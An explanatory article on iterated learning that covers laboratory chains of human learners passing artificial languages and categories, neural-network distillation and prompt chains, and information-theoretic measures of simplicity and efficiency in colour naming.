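# How Concepts Change When Each Learner Is Taught by the Last: Iterated Learning and Model Distillation

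## What it means to pass a concept down a chain of learners

Iterated learning is the process of learning a behaviour from someone who learned it in the same way. Children learn a language from adults who learned it as children, and young zebra finches learn their song from older finches. *Iterated learning and the evolution of language* (Kirby, Griffiths and Smith, 2014) traces the laboratory study of the process to Frederic Bartlett, a psychologist who in the 1930s had people reproduce a drawing from memory and then gave each reproduction to the next person to memorise. Since the late 1990s, linguists have simulated the process on computers to find out where the structure of language comes from. It also occurs in machine learning, where developers often train one model on the outputs of another. In all these settings, what a learner acquires differs slightly from what the teacher knew,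 and over many learners these differences tend to make the system simpler and more regular.

### One chain, and the terms it illustrates

In *Simplicity and informativeness in semantic category systems*, Carr, Smith and colleagues (2020) passed names for 64 circles down chains of learners. The circles came in eight sizes, and each contained a line at one of eight angles. The first participant in a chain saw 32 of the circles with made-up names, such as *pov*, *reb*, *wud* and *zix*, which the experimenters had assigned at random. After four rounds of training, the participant had to name all 64 circles, including the 32 they had not seen. Half of those answers became the training examples for the next participant, and so on for at least ten people. Participants did not know they were in a chain, and their only incentive was a small payment per correct answer, so they had no reason to make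 the names useful to anyone else.

Each person here is one *generation*, and the sequence of people is a *chain*. A *concept* is a group of things that a learner treats as alike. A concept whose members share a name, as the *zix* circles do, is a *category*.

Only 32 of the 64 names reach the next person. This limit on how much of one learner's system gets through to the next is the *transmission bottleneck*. Showing few examples is one way to create it. In a simulation of their own set-up, Carr and colleagues found that less practice, or more mistakes in the labels, had much the same effect. Memory can also create a bottleneck. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes chains of people who each copied an abstract drawing. The drawings kept their complexity when the original stayed in view, but became steadily simpler when people had to draw from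 memory, even though every copyist had seen the whole picture.

The training examples don't determine what the person should call the other 32 circles. With four names available, there are $4^{32}$ ways to name them, about 18 billion billion, and every one fits the examples perfectly. A learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well is called *inductive bias*. Someone who calls a large circle *zix* because a slightly smaller one was *zix* has a bias toward giving similar things the same name. Neural networks need a bias for the same reason. *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space* (Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett, 2020) starts from the fact that many functions fit any finite training set, so something besides the data has to determine which one is learned.

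Probability theory has a compact way to write this down. Let $h$ be a hypothesis, for example one complete way of naming the 64 circles, and let $d$ be the examples the learner has seen. Bayes' rule says

$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(d \mid h)\,P(h).$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the hypothesis predicts the examples. The second, $P(h)$, is the *prior*, the probability the learner gives the hypothesis before seeing any examples. The first factor is the same for all namings that fit the 32 examples equally well, so only the prior distinguishes them. A prior can include habits from earlier experience, so it need not be innate.

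A bias too weak to notice in one person may have a large effect over a chain, because each new learner applies it again. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) presents iterated learning as a standard solution to what linguists call the problem of linkage, which is to explain how slight preferences in individuals become structural properties of languages.

Other things besides learning can shape a system of names. *Expressivity* is the number of different meanings that a system's labels can tell apart. If a participant forgets *wud* and calls those circles *pov*, the system drops from four distinctions to three, and everyone further down the chain has one name fewer to learn. In the extreme case, the system is *degenerate*: a single name covers every circle, so it can be learned from one example but is useless for saying which circle one means. A system with 64 unrelated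 names, which linguists call *holistic*, is fully expressive, but it cannot pass intact through a bottleneck of 32 examples, because learners cannot guess the names they haven't heard.

Human languages largely escape this dilemma through *compositionality*, which means that the meaning of a whole expression follows from its parts and how they are combined. Kirby's example is the phrase "cyan pentagon", which any English speaker understands even though hardly anyone has heard it. The circles experiment could not have produced compositional names, because participants picked from four fixed names. Kirby and colleagues illustrate one chain from a different experiment, with an artificial language, in which a bouncing black circle ended up as *nehoplo*, a bouncing black triangle as *nekiplo* and a bouncing blue circle as *lahoplo*. To cover every combination of three colours, three shapes and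 three movements, a language like this needs nine parts, while a holistic one needs 27 names. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (2015) attributes such structure to a trade-off between learning, which favours systems that compress well, and communication, which favours expressive ones.

### How one model can teach another

A model can pass on what it has learned in several ways, and they differ in how much gets through.

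*Distillation* means training a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs. Suppose the teacher is a network that names the circles, and one circle lies near the border between two categories. The network's output for it might be 60% *zix*, 35% *pov* and 5% for the other names. This full set of probabilities, called a *soft label*, shows that the case was close, which the single answer *zix* would not. In the form that Mobahi and colleagues describe, the student trains on both the teacher's probabilities and the original labels, and it often does better than a student trained on the original labels alone.

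The teacher can instead produce a sample of outputs, which is all the student sees. This method most closely matches the human chains. Carlsson, Dubhashi and Regier (2023) used it with small neural networks that name colours in *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems*. Each generation begins with newly initialised networks, and the new speaker trains on 300 colour–name pairs from the previous speaker. The colours are drawn with replacement from a set of 330, so many repeat. Even if every colour were equally likely to be drawn, a learner would see only about 60% of them on average.

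In *self-distillation*, the teacher and student have the same architecture, and the student's predictions can become the targets for another round. Mobahi and colleagues study a version in which the training inputs stay the same, but after the first round the model's predictions replace the original target values. Each round uses every example and adds no new information about the task, so any change in the outcome must come from the training itself rather than from a bottleneck of missing examples. In their case, the training includes a built-in preference for some functions over others.

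*Self-training* here means training a language model on text sampled from an earlier model in the same chain. (In older work, the word refers to methods that learn from data with few or no labels.) The best-known hazard of self-training is *model collapse*, in which generative models trained repeatedly on model outputs lose rare content and variety. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026), by its title, places this loss in the same family as the human chains.

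Finally, a large language model can learn from examples in its prompt without changing its weights. Imel and Zaslavsky (2025) use this to build chains in *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*. The prompt gives invented names for some colours, the model names all 330 colours in the study, and a sample of its answers goes into the next prompt. Prompt chains are now a common tool, and *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (2026) lists uses that range from studying the drift of text to the evolution of cooperation.

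| Chain | What the next learner gets | What limits it | Does the learner start fresh? | Do the original data remain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Carr and colleagues) | Names for 32 of 64 circles | Missing examples, memory | New to the names, but with a lifetime of other learning | No |
| Networks with sampled labels (Carlsson and colleagues) | 300 colour–name pairs | Missing examples, length of training | Yes, from random weights | No |
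| Distillation with soft labels | Probabilities over all answers | Choice of inputs, size and training of the student | Depends on the design | Often, alongside the teacher's outputs |
| Self-distillation (Mobahi and colleagues) | Predictions for every training input | The preference built into training | Yes, a new fit each round | The inputs do, the labels do not |
| Self-training | Text from an earlier model | Amount of text, length of training | Depends on the design | Depends on the design |
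| Prompt chain (Imel and Zaslavsky) | Colour–name pairs in a prompt | Number of examples in the prompt | No, the trained weights stay | Not in the prompt |

In an idealised chain, nothing is lost. *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) cites the result that if every learner passes on its complete probability distribution over hypotheses, and the next uses it as its prior, the chain behaves like a single learner who has seen the evidence from every generation. A sampled label conveys none of the teacher's uncertainty. Soft labels convey a little of it, because they show how unsure the teacher is about the name of a particular circle, but not how unsure it is about the whole system.

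A participant in an experiment already speaks a language, and a language model has read an enormous amount about colour before it sees its first invented name, so neither starts fresh. If either one produces familiar-looking categories, the cause may be a general preference in how it learns or a memory of categories it already knows. Invented names make direct recall harder, but they do not remove the old categories from the person's memory or the model's weights. The small networks of Carlsson and colleagues avoid this problem, but they are much less like the models that people use.

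### Scoring a category system

Showing that a system has become simpler or better over a chain requires a numerical measure. The most direct measure of simplicity is *description length*, the number of bits in the shortest exact description of the system. Carr and colleagues lay the circles out on a grid and describe each category as a set of rectangles. Four categories that form solid blocks have a short description, while four scattered at random have a long one because they need many small rectangles. Having fewer categories shortens the description, and so does keeping the members of each category together.

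Description length takes no account of how useful the names are. For that, many studies use the *Information Bottleneck* (IB), a formal trade-off between complexity and accuracy. Zaslavsky, Kemp and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient human-like semantic representations via the Information Bottleneck principle*, apply it to colour names as follows. A speaker has a colour in mind, and because colour perception is imprecise, the speaker's meaning $M$ is a probability distribution centred on that colour and spread over similar ones. The speaker says a word $W$, and the listener uses it to reconstruct the meaning. *Complexity* is the information, in bits, that words carry about the speaker's meaning, written $I(M;W)$. *Accuracy* is the information they carry about the thing meant, $I(W;U)$, where $U$ is the actual colour. The best system is the one that minimises

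$$F_\beta = I(M;W) - \beta\, I(W;U),$$

that is, complexity minus $\beta$ times accuracy. The number $\beta$ sets how much a bit of accuracy is worth. When $\beta$ is 1 or less, no gain in accuracy pays for the added complexity, and one word for everything is optimal. As $\beta$ grows, the optimal system makes more distinctions, until every colour has its own word.

Suppose speakers need to refer to four shades of grey equally often, and each shade always gets the same name. If one word covers all four shades, hearing it doesn't help a listener tell which shade is meant, so complexity is 0 bits. If two words cover two shades each, complexity is 1 bit, and if each shade has its own word, it is 2 bits.

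Accuracy depends on the blur. In an example with four shades, a speaker thinking of shade 2 puts probability 1/2 on that shade and 1/4 on each neighbour. Shades 1 and 4 have only one neighbour, so a speaker thinking of either puts 3/4 on that shade and 1/4 on its neighbour. If one word covers shades 1 and 2, the listener averages the two meanings to get probabilities of 1/2, 3/8, 1/8 and 0 for the four shades. The word reduces the listener's uncertainty from 2 bits to about 1.41, so its accuracy is 0.59 bits. The word for shades 3 and 4 has the same accuracy by symmetry. If one word instead covers the two ends, shades 1 and 4, the average is 3/8, 1/8, 1/8 and 3/8. This leaves 1.81 bits of uncertainty, for an accuracy of 0.19 bits, and the word for the two middle shades is equally accurate.

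| Naming system | Complexity (bits) | Accuracy (bits) | $F_\beta$ at $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word for all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two words, neighbours together (1–2, 3–4) | 1 | 0.59 | −0.78 |
| Two words, opposite ends together (1–4, 2–3) | 1 | 0.19 | 0.43 |
| Four words | 2 | 0.84 | −0.53 |

Both two-word systems use 1 bit, but grouping neighbours keeps about three times as much accuracy because perception is blurred. If speakers and listeners perceived every shade exactly, any split into two pairs would supply exactly 1 bit of accuracy, and sensible categories would score no better than silly ones under the IB. The table also shows that the best system depends on $\beta$. With fixed names, one word is best up to a $\beta$ of about 1.7, two words with neighbours together are best from there to 4, and four words are best above 4.

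Researchers then measure a system's *efficiency loss*, which is the gap between its $F_\beta$ and the lowest possible value, divided by $\beta$, at the $\beta$ that fits the system best. A loss of zero means that no system of the same complexity could be more accurate. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that colour naming in 110 languages of non-industrialised societies, and in American English, comes close to this limit. The average loss was 0.18, compared with 0.70 under an older scheme that measures complexity by counting common colour terms. Colour is well suited to this analysis because there are good models of how people perceive it. In other domains, researchers have to decide what the meanings are and how they overlap, and *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025) points out that existing applications often make these choices ad hoc.

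The Information Bottleneck (IB) is different from the transmission bottleneck. The IB concerns how a single word passes between a speaker and a listener who already know the language, while the transmission bottleneck concerns how the language itself passes to a learner who doesn't know it yet. Someone could study the two words for grey for a year, with almost no transmission bottleneck, and each word would still carry 1 bit. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game with each other. The networks developed colour names about as efficient as those of human languages, without any chain of generations.

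The IB also doesn't depend on what the words sound like, so swapping *pov* and *zix* changes nothing. For languages whose labels have internal parts, researchers use *topographic similarity*, a measure of whether similar meanings get similar forms. They measure the distance between every pair of meanings and between the corresponding labels, then correlate the two sets of distances. In the artificial language that includes *nehoplo*, eight labels describe black or blue circles or triangles that bounce or loop. Among these, changing one, two or three features of the scene always changes the label by two, four or six single-letter edits respectively, which gives a perfect correlation of 1. A holistic language would score around 0. A high score suggests compositionality without proving it, since labels that grew longer as objects grew larger would also score well.

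### Simple, efficient and human-like

These scores don't measure whether a system resembles the ones people use. That comparison requires human data, and colour has the most. The World Color Survey recorded how speakers of those 110 languages name 330 colour chips. To compare a model's naming with a human language, Imel and Zaslavsky report *alignment*, which is one minus the normalised information distance. When every chip has one fixed name, alignment is the information the two groupings share, divided by the larger of their two entropies. It is 1 when the groupings are identical, even if the words differ, and 0 when knowing a chip's group in one gives no information about its group in the other. In the grey example, the two-word system that groups neighbours together has an alignment of 1/2 with the four-word system and 0 with the other two-word system, although both two-word systems have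 the same complexity.

Imel and Zaslavsky average a system's alignment over all the surveyed languages, while Carlsson and colleagues use only its alignment with the most similar language. This affects how to read the results, because a system that copied one language exactly would get a perfect score under Carlsson and colleagues' method but a middling one under Imel and Zaslavsky's, since the languages differ from each other.

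"Simple", "efficient" and "human-like" are therefore three different measurements, and a system can score well on one but not another. Using one word for everything is the simplest possible system. It also has no efficiency loss, since nothing with zero complexity can be more accurate, but none of the surveyed languages names colours that way. Systems with the same IB complexity can also differ in description length. The two groupings of the greys both have a complexity of 1 bit, but the one that joins the opposite ends takes longer to describe because one of its categories is in two pieces. Carr and colleagues warn against confusing two senses of "compression": a short description of the whole system, and the loss of detail when a single word covers many meanings.

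Carlsson and colleagues tested directly whether efficient colour-naming systems resemble human ones. They generated 800 artificial systems, with complexities in the human range, by placing three to ten category centres at random among the colours and letting each colour's name depend on how near the centres were. All were highly efficient, and on average they were more efficient than the human languages, yet 38% were unlike every language in the survey. The cut-off for "unlike" came from examples the researchers had picked out, so the exact percentage is somewhat arbitrary, but only a very different cut-off would remove the mismatch between efficient and human systems. They also built systems that divide colours by hue alone. Networks generalised these from partial examples at least as well as they did human systems, so they were easy to learn, but they were not especially efficient. For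 languages with only three colour terms, the human systems differ visibly from the most efficient one.

A system of categories can become simpler as it passes down a chain of learners without becoming more efficient, and even a more efficient system may not be closer to the one people use. When each AI model in a chain learns its categories from the previous model's outputs, do the categories move toward the ones people use or away from them?

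## People passing artificial languages to one another

By the mid-2000s, linguists had many computer simulations in which structure appeared as a language passed from one simulated learner to the next. Sceptics doubted that these learners were much like people. The linguist Derek Bickerton called the work a case of "looking for your car-keys where the street-lamps are". Kirby, Cornish and Smith (2008), in *Cumulative cultural evolution in the laboratory*, responded by running the same kind of chain with human participants.

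### Losing words, or building them from parts

Kirby and colleagues ran four chains of ten university students, who thought they were learning an alien's language. The language had a word for each of 27 pictures. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in black, blue or red, with an arrow showing whether it moved horizontally, bounced or spiralled. At the start of a chain, the words were random strings of two to four syllables, like *kihemiwi*. Each participant saw 14 of the pictures with their words, six times each, and then typed a word for each of the 27. Those answers became the language for the next participant, who saw a new random selection of 14. None of the participants guessed that they were learning from another person's answers, and many did not notice that the test included pictures they had never seen.

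The researchers used two scores. *Transmission error* is the average difference between the words that two successive participants gave to the same picture. It counts single-letter edits and adjusts for word length, with 0 meaning identical words and 1 meaning words with nothing in common. Changing *nehoplo* to *nekiplo* takes two edits in seven letters, an error of 0.29. The *structure* score is based on topographic similarity, the correlation between distances in meaning and distances in form. The researchers shuffled the words among the pictures 1,000 times and calculated how many standard deviations the real correlation was above the shuffled average.

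Over ten generations, error fell by 0.75 on average and structure rose by 5.6 standard deviations. Toward the end of some chains, people reproduced all 27 of their predecessor's answers, although they had seen only 14 of them.

The languages became this easy by losing words. All four chains started with 27 different words and ended with between two and five. In the most extreme case, one word covered every picture but one.

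People could name pictures they had not seen because the surviving words covered groups of similar pictures. Having fewer words would not have been enough. If one word meant both a black spiralling triangle and a red bouncing square, a learner would have to see both to know it. In one chain, by the fourth participant, *tuge* meant anything that moved horizontally, while the other words still followed no clear pattern. By the sixth, *poi* meant most things that spiralled, but blue triangles and squares were *tupin* and red ones were *tupim*. The seventh participant kept only two of these exceptions and the eighth kept none. That left a language of five words, which the last two participants passed on unchanged.

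The languages in all four chains eventually stopped distinguishing colours. One participant concluded that "color is not important to these aliens". Kirby and colleagues connect the loss to people's known tendency to expect words to refer to shapes.

The researchers then ran four more chains with one change. If several training pictures shared a word, they kept one of the pictures at random and removed the others. A word like *poi* could then appear with only one picture, so the next learner had no evidence that it covered a whole group. The participants did the same task as before and had no way of knowing about the filter.

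With the filter, error fell by 0.43 and structure rose by 6.8, but the languages kept far more words.

| Chain | Start | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, chain 1 | 27 | 17 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| No filter, chain 2 | 27 | 17 | 8 | 6 | 4 |
| No filter, chain 3 | 27 | 24 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| No filter, chain 4 | 27 | 23 | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Filter, chain 1 | 27 | 23 | 17 | 21 | 16 |
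| Filter, chain 2 | 27 | 26 | 10 | 16 | 12 |
| Filter, chain 3 | 27 | 11 | 14 | 17 | 12 |
| Filter, chain 4 | 27 | 19 | 17 | 17 | 23 |

The structure score rises in both experiments because any match between similar meanings and similar forms raises it. A language can score well by using the same word for all the spiralling pictures, or by giving them different words with the same ending. To tell these apart, one has to look at the words. The next table compares the five-word language with the one that includes *nehoplo*, from the ninth generation of a filtered chain.

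| Picture | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Black circle, bouncing | *miniku* | *nehoplo* |
| Blue circle, bouncing | *miniku* | *lahoplo* |
| Red circle, bouncing | *miniku* | *rehoplo* |
| Black triangle, bouncing | *tupin* | *nekiplo* |
| Black square, bouncing | *tupim* | *nereplo* |
| Black circle, spiralling | *poi* | *nehopilu* |
| Blue circle, spiralling | *poi* | *lahopilu* |
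| Black circle, moving horizontally | *tuge* | *neheki* |
| Blue circle, moving horizontally | *tuge* | *lahoki* |

In the right-hand column, the first letter gives the colour (*n* for black, *l* for blue, *r* for red) and the ending gives the movement. The middle depends mostly on the shape, but the word for the bouncing red triangle, *rahoplo*, for example, has the same middle as the word for the blue circle. One word in the language, *renana*, fits no pattern.

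Apart from the random starting languages, this language is the only one in the filtered chains with a different word for each of the 27 pictures. The next participant reduced the number of different words to 23, and two of the other chains ended with 12 each. The filter stopped the languages from collapsing, but it rarely produced a different word for every picture.

Since the participants already spoke a language with meaningful word parts, they might have imposed its grammar on the alien one. Kirby and colleagues answer that word parts should then have appeared without the filter too. This is a good reason to think the filter mattered, but it leaves open whether people with no experience of word parts would have found this solution.

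Four chains is also a very small sample. With the filter, the gain in structure varied so much between chains that it is significant at the usual 5% level only on a one-sided test, which counts only changes in the predicted direction. Beckner and colleagues (2017), in *The emergence of linguistic structure in an online iterated learning task*, reanalysed the data and found that compositionality rose and then appeared to fall. They could not explain the fall and attributed it to chance in a small dataset. They then ran 24 chains of ten generations with participants recruited online. According to *Iterated learning and the evolution of compositional structure*, this was a version of the filtered experiment in which participants named groups of one, two or three objects in three shapes and three colours.

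In the larger experiment, the languages again became more compositional, but the trend levelled off before the tenth generation. Beckner and colleagues also found that word parts appeared for some dimensions of meaning before others. These results, from six times as many chains, support the 2008 finding that structure emerges but contradict the idea that every further generation adds more of it.

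### Simplicity against expressivity

In ordinary life, nobody filters ambiguous words out of what a child hears. If real languages undergo similar filtering, communication is the most likely cause, because a speaker whose word could mean nine things will often be misunderstood. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby (2013), in *Linguistic structure is an evolutionary trade-off between simplicity and expressivity*, built a simulation in which they could vary the demands of learning and communication separately.

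Each meaning in their language has two features with two possible values each, which gives the four meanings 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each word is two letters long, and each letter is *a* or *b*. There are 256 ways to assign words to meanings. Only 24 of them give every meaning its own word, and only four of those are compositional. The simulated learners use Bayes' rule with a prior that favours languages with short descriptions, so degenerate languages have the highest prior probability overall, and compositional languages have the highest among the 24 fully expressive ones.

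Two agents learn from 20 examples and then talk for 40 rounds, and 20 of their utterances become the next training set. In each round, the speaker has to single out one of three meanings. It gives its usual word for that meaning a weight of

$$\left(\frac{1}{a}\right)^{\gamma}(1-\varepsilon),$$

where $a$ is the number of the three meanings that the word covers, $\varepsilon = 0.05$ allows for slips, and $\gamma$ sets how strongly the speaker avoids ambiguity. Each of the three other words has a weight of $\varepsilon/3$, and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. When $\gamma = 0$, ambiguity makes no difference and the speaker uses its usual word 95% of the time. When $\gamma = 3$ and one word covers all three meanings, the weight of that word drops to about 0.035 and the speaker uses it only about 41% of the time. Otherwise it says something else, so the listener and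 the next generation begin to hear different words for different meanings.

The researchers varied the demands of learning by either replacing the pair with new agents at every generation or keeping the same pair throughout. All the simulations began with a holistic language. The table shows an example of the kind of language that dominated in the end.

| Simulation | Type that dominated | Word for 00 | Word for 01 | Word for 10 | Word for 11 |
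|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New agents, no penalty for ambiguity | Degenerate | *aa* | *aa* | *aa* | *aa* |
| Same agents, penalty | Holistic | *aa* | *ba* | *ab* | *bb* |
| New agents, penalty | Compositional | *aa* | *ab* | *ba* | *bb* |

(The holistic example would be compositional if its letters swapped places. The model does not count it because it requires the first letter to express the first feature.)

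The pair that stays together has no reason to change its language. Each conversation adds to the evidence for that language in the agents' memories, and this evidence outweighs their preference for simplicity. New agents have no such memories, so the preference affects them more.

*Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* (Kirby, Tamariz, Cornish and Smith, 2015) reported a matching contrast between groups of people. Pairs of participants used an artificial language to communicate about a set of items. In some chains, each pair's language was passed to a new pair, and after several generations the words had parts that systematically expressed features of the items. Other pairs kept playing with each other, without newcomers, and ended up with a separate label for each item, and items with features in common did not have similar labels. No group learned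 without communicating, so the comparison for that case is with the unfiltered chains of 2008, in which most of the words disappeared. *Compositional structure can emerge without generational transmission* (Raviv, Meyer and Lev-Ari, 2019) describes the design in detail and disputes the 2015 paper's conclusion.

Researchers interpret these results as a trade-off between expressivity and *compressibility*, which means having a short description. People who learn a language from limited exposure tend to lose or regularise what doesn't fit a simple pattern, while people who have to make themselves understood keep distinctions. *How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (Smith, 2018) describes compositional languages as the simplest systems that still express as much as their users need.

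Drawings show a similar pattern. Smith, Tamariz and Kirby cite a 2007 experiment in which partners repeatedly drew concepts for each other and developed a separate symbol for each concept. In a 2011 study, new pairs learned from the drawings of earlier pairs, and the concepts came in related families, such as teacher, school and teaching. Over the generations, people began to use one part of a drawing to show the field, such as education, and another to show whether the concept was a person, a building or an activity.

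The researchers gave the simulated learners a preference for simple languages, so the simulation can only show that this preference would be enough to produce the pattern. The experiments with people go further by showing that the pattern does occur, though they don't show exactly which preference causes it.

### Structure without new learners

Raviv and colleagues agree that a language becomes compositional only under pressure to be both compressible and expressive, but they deny that the pressure to be compressible has to come from new generations of learners. In the 2015 experiment, participants who stayed in the same pair had only one partner and a fixed, fairly small set of items, so given enough rounds they could memorise a label for every item. In everyday life, people talk to many others and keep encountering things they have no word for.

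Raviv and colleagues therefore put 24 Dutch speakers into six groups of four, and each group began by inventing words for eight scenes. Each scene showed one of four unfamiliar shapes moving at some angle. It also had a unique fill pattern, so participants could have given every scene an unrelated name based on its pattern. Group members then played guessing games in pairs, where one person typed a description and the other tried to pick the right scene out of eight. They changed partners every round, and the researchers added three new scenes per round until there were 23. The same four people took part for the whole session, which lasted about two hours.

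The languages became significantly more structured over the rounds. Even in the final round, however, two group members' labels for the same scene shared on average only about half their characters, and the increase in agreement just missed statistical significance. An earlier pilot with three groups had found structure mainly in the words for shape, and perhaps in only two of the groups. But when Raviv and colleagues combined the six new groups with 18 others, of four or eight people, the main result held. In that analysis, having several partners contributed more to structure than having a growing set of scenes.

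Earlier work had suggested that conversation alone could produce compositional languages. Raviv and colleagues cite a 2007 study in which 12% of pairs invented compositional codes for shapes and patterns. Smith notes that the simulation in the 2015 paper also produced compositional languages without new generations if the agents had seen little of the language beforehand or relied only on their last few exchanges.

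New generations are thus one of several sources of pressure toward simplicity. Someone who has to name a scene for the first time so that three different partners will understand is much like a learner who has seen 14 pictures out of 27. A pattern helps both of them where memorised labels can't. The 2008 chains still show that structure can emerge among people who never communicate and don't intend to improve the language, whereas Raviv's groups were trying to be understood and competed for a cash prize.

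### Weak biases that add up

In these experiments a language could change in so many ways that it is hard to tell how strong any one person's bias was. A bias is easier to measure when learners have only one choice to make, such as which of two plural endings to use when nothing in the language determines it. Natural languages rarely if ever have this kind of variation. When adults learn an artificial language that has it, they mostly reproduce the mixture they heard, while children tend to settle on one form.

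*Language learning, language use and the evolution of linguistic variation* (Smith, Perfors and colleagues, 2017) reviews two experiments that passed artificial languages with unpredictable variation down chains of adults. In both, the variation gradually disappeared, although each person had only a weak bias against it. Reali and Griffiths (2009) used names for objects. The prior that best described their participants was U-shaped, meaning that before hearing any examples, a learner expects a given name to be used almost always or almost never. Enough examples can overcome that expectation, which is why a single learner may show little sign of it.

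Smith and Wonnacott (2010) taught people an artificial language for describing scenes with moving animals. When there were two animals, the description ended in *fip* or *tay*, at random. Most people who learned this language used the two markers in proportions statistically indistinguishable from those they were taught. After five generations, though, the choice had become predictable. In some chains one marker disappeared. More often both survived, but each noun always took the same one, so the word for cow might take *fip* and the word for pig *tay*.

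A simple count of the markers may not reveal that second outcome, because both may remain equally common. The researchers therefore measured how uncertain the marker is once the noun is known. In the example with cows and pigs, the marker has 1 bit of uncertainty overall and none once the noun is known.

The process starts with accidents. Someone who tries to reproduce a perfect mixture will happen to use *fip* a little more with some nouns and *tay* with others. The next learner picks up this slight imbalance and exaggerates it, and so on down the chain. Chance decides which noun gets which marker, while the bias makes it likely that each noun ends up with only one. (How closely a chain's final state matches its learners' prior is a separate question, which probability theory can answer for idealised learners.)

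If accidents matter this much, learning from several people should slow the process, because their accidents partly cancel out. Smith, Perfors and colleagues tested this with 150 participants. In ten chains, each person learned from one predecessor. In ten others, two people at each generation learned from the combined answers of the previous two. The choice of marker became predictable in both, but significantly more slowly with two teachers. Telling learners which of the two had produced each sentence made no difference. In a simulation with ten teachers, the original proportions were largely intact after five generations.

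This makes it harder to infer learners' biases from their language. Their bias may have been weak even if the language has no exceptions, and they may still have had one if it is full of variation.

### Parts without meanings

The word parts in the filtered chains stood for colours, shapes and movements, so they might have arisen because people had those meanings to express. In *Cultural evolution creates the statistical structure of language*, Arnon and Kirby (2024) asked whether parts would appear when there was nothing to express. They reanalysed an experiment based on the electronic game Simon, in which a player watches coloured lights flash and tries to repeat the sequence. Each participant copied 60 sequences, and the next person was given those copies to repeat. Each of the six chains had ten people and began with random sequences of 12 lights in four colours.

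Arnon and Kirby looked for parts using a cue that infants use to find words in speech. In "pretty baby", only a few syllables can follow "pre", so "ty" is fairly predictable. Almost any word could follow "pretty", so "ba" is much less predictable. A sudden drop in predictability suggests a boundary. The researchers used all 60 sequences of lights in a set to calculate how likely each colour was, given the two before it. They placed a boundary wherever this probability fell to less than 0.425 times the previous one, as in a fall from 0.35 to 0.13. Drops that steep made up only 5% of the changes in the random starting sequences.

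As the chains went on, people made fewer copying errors and the sequences broke into shorter units. Within a unit, each colour became easier to predict from the ones before it. Probabilities across boundaries stayed low, but unlike the rise within units, this isn't informative, because the method places boundaries where probability is low.

Some units also became much more common than others. In the random sets almost every unit appeared once, but later the most frequent appeared five to ten times as often as the rarest. Word frequencies in human languages follow a *Zipfian distribution*, in which a word's frequency is roughly proportional to one divided by its rank, so the second most common word appears about half as often as the first, and the tenth about a tenth as often. The light sequences moved closer to this pattern with each generation. Arnon and Kirby suggest that when people happen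 to produce a pair of colours slightly too often, the pair becomes easier for the next person to recognise and repeat, and so even more common.

The researchers did not design the experiment to look for parts, so its setup is less likely to have favored finding them. The experiment also separates recurring parts from compositionality, which the alien languages combined. Recurring parts can emerge just because people find them easier to copy. Compositionality also requires the parts to have meanings, and in the 2008 chains it appeared only when something prevented one word from covering many pictures.

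Arnon and Kirby also argue that the skewed frequencies themselves make the sequences easier to learn. Participants made fewer errors when the frequencies in their sequences were more skewed (error and evenness had a correlation of 0.52). But skew increased and errors fell over the same ten generations, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. They cite better evidence from separate experiments, in which people more easily picked out the words of an artificial language when some words were much more frequent than others.

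## People passing categories to one another

The alien languages changed from one learner to the next, but they always described the same pictures. The experimenters had made the pictures vary in colour, shape and movement, so participants only had to settle which of these distinctions to name. In other chains, people pass on the categories themselves. Each person sees a few items with their names and works out where each name stops applying. The results could show how people prefer to divide things up, if chains do bring out such preferences.

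### Chains with a predictable outcome

One way researchers can check this is to run a chain where they already know the learners' preference. Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky did so in *Iterated learning* (2007), using relations between two quantities. Earlier experiments had shown that people initially assume one quantity rises with the other in a straight line, and need the least training to learn that relation.

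Participants saw a blue bar of a certain width and set the height of a red bar to go with it. A yellow bar then showed them the correct height. After 50 rounds they responded to 50 more blue bars without feedback, half of which had new widths, and these responses became the next participant's training. The experiment had 32 chains of nine psychology students each. In the first participant's training, the relation between width and height was a rising line in eight chains, a falling line in eight, a U-shaped curve in eight and random in the other eight.

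In 28 of the 32 chains, people produced a rising line within a few generations, including all eight chains that began with the U-shaped curve. The other four chains ended with a falling line. Three of them had started with one, so perhaps nine generations were too few to get rid of it. The fourth had started with random pairs, which suggests people also have a weaker preference for falling lines. Kalish and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, but they would have needed far more data to show that the chains had finished changing.

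Griffiths, Christian and Kalish (2006), in *Revealing Priors on Category Structures Through Iterated Learning*, applied the same idea to categories. They used category structures that psychologists had already studied closely, so they knew which ones people find easy. They also showed that one person can form a whole chain, with their answers on one trial determining what they see on the next. In their fuller study, *Using category structures to test iterated learning as a method for identifying inductive biases* (2008), they concluded that the method reveals learners' biases. That makes it reasonable to use chains when the biases are unknown.

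### Colour terms and the World Color Survey

Languages with few colour terms tend to divide colours in similar ways. If a language has three terms, one usually covers light colours, one dark colours and one reddish colours. Some researchers attribute these patterns to the demands of talking about colour with other people, and others to how people see and learn colours. In *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013) tested whether seeing and learning would be enough to produce the patterns, using chains of learners who did not talk to one another.

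In each chain, 13 people in turn learned invented terms for colours. The colours were screen versions of the 330 chips in the World Color Survey, which cover 40 hues at eight levels of lightness, plus ten shades from black to white. The researchers capped the number of terms at between two and six, far below the 11 basic colour terms of English, so that participants had to divide the colours in unfamiliar ways. Twenty chains began with the terms scattered over the chips at random. Ten others began with neat divisions by hue or by lightness, to check whether the starting point eventually stopped mattering.

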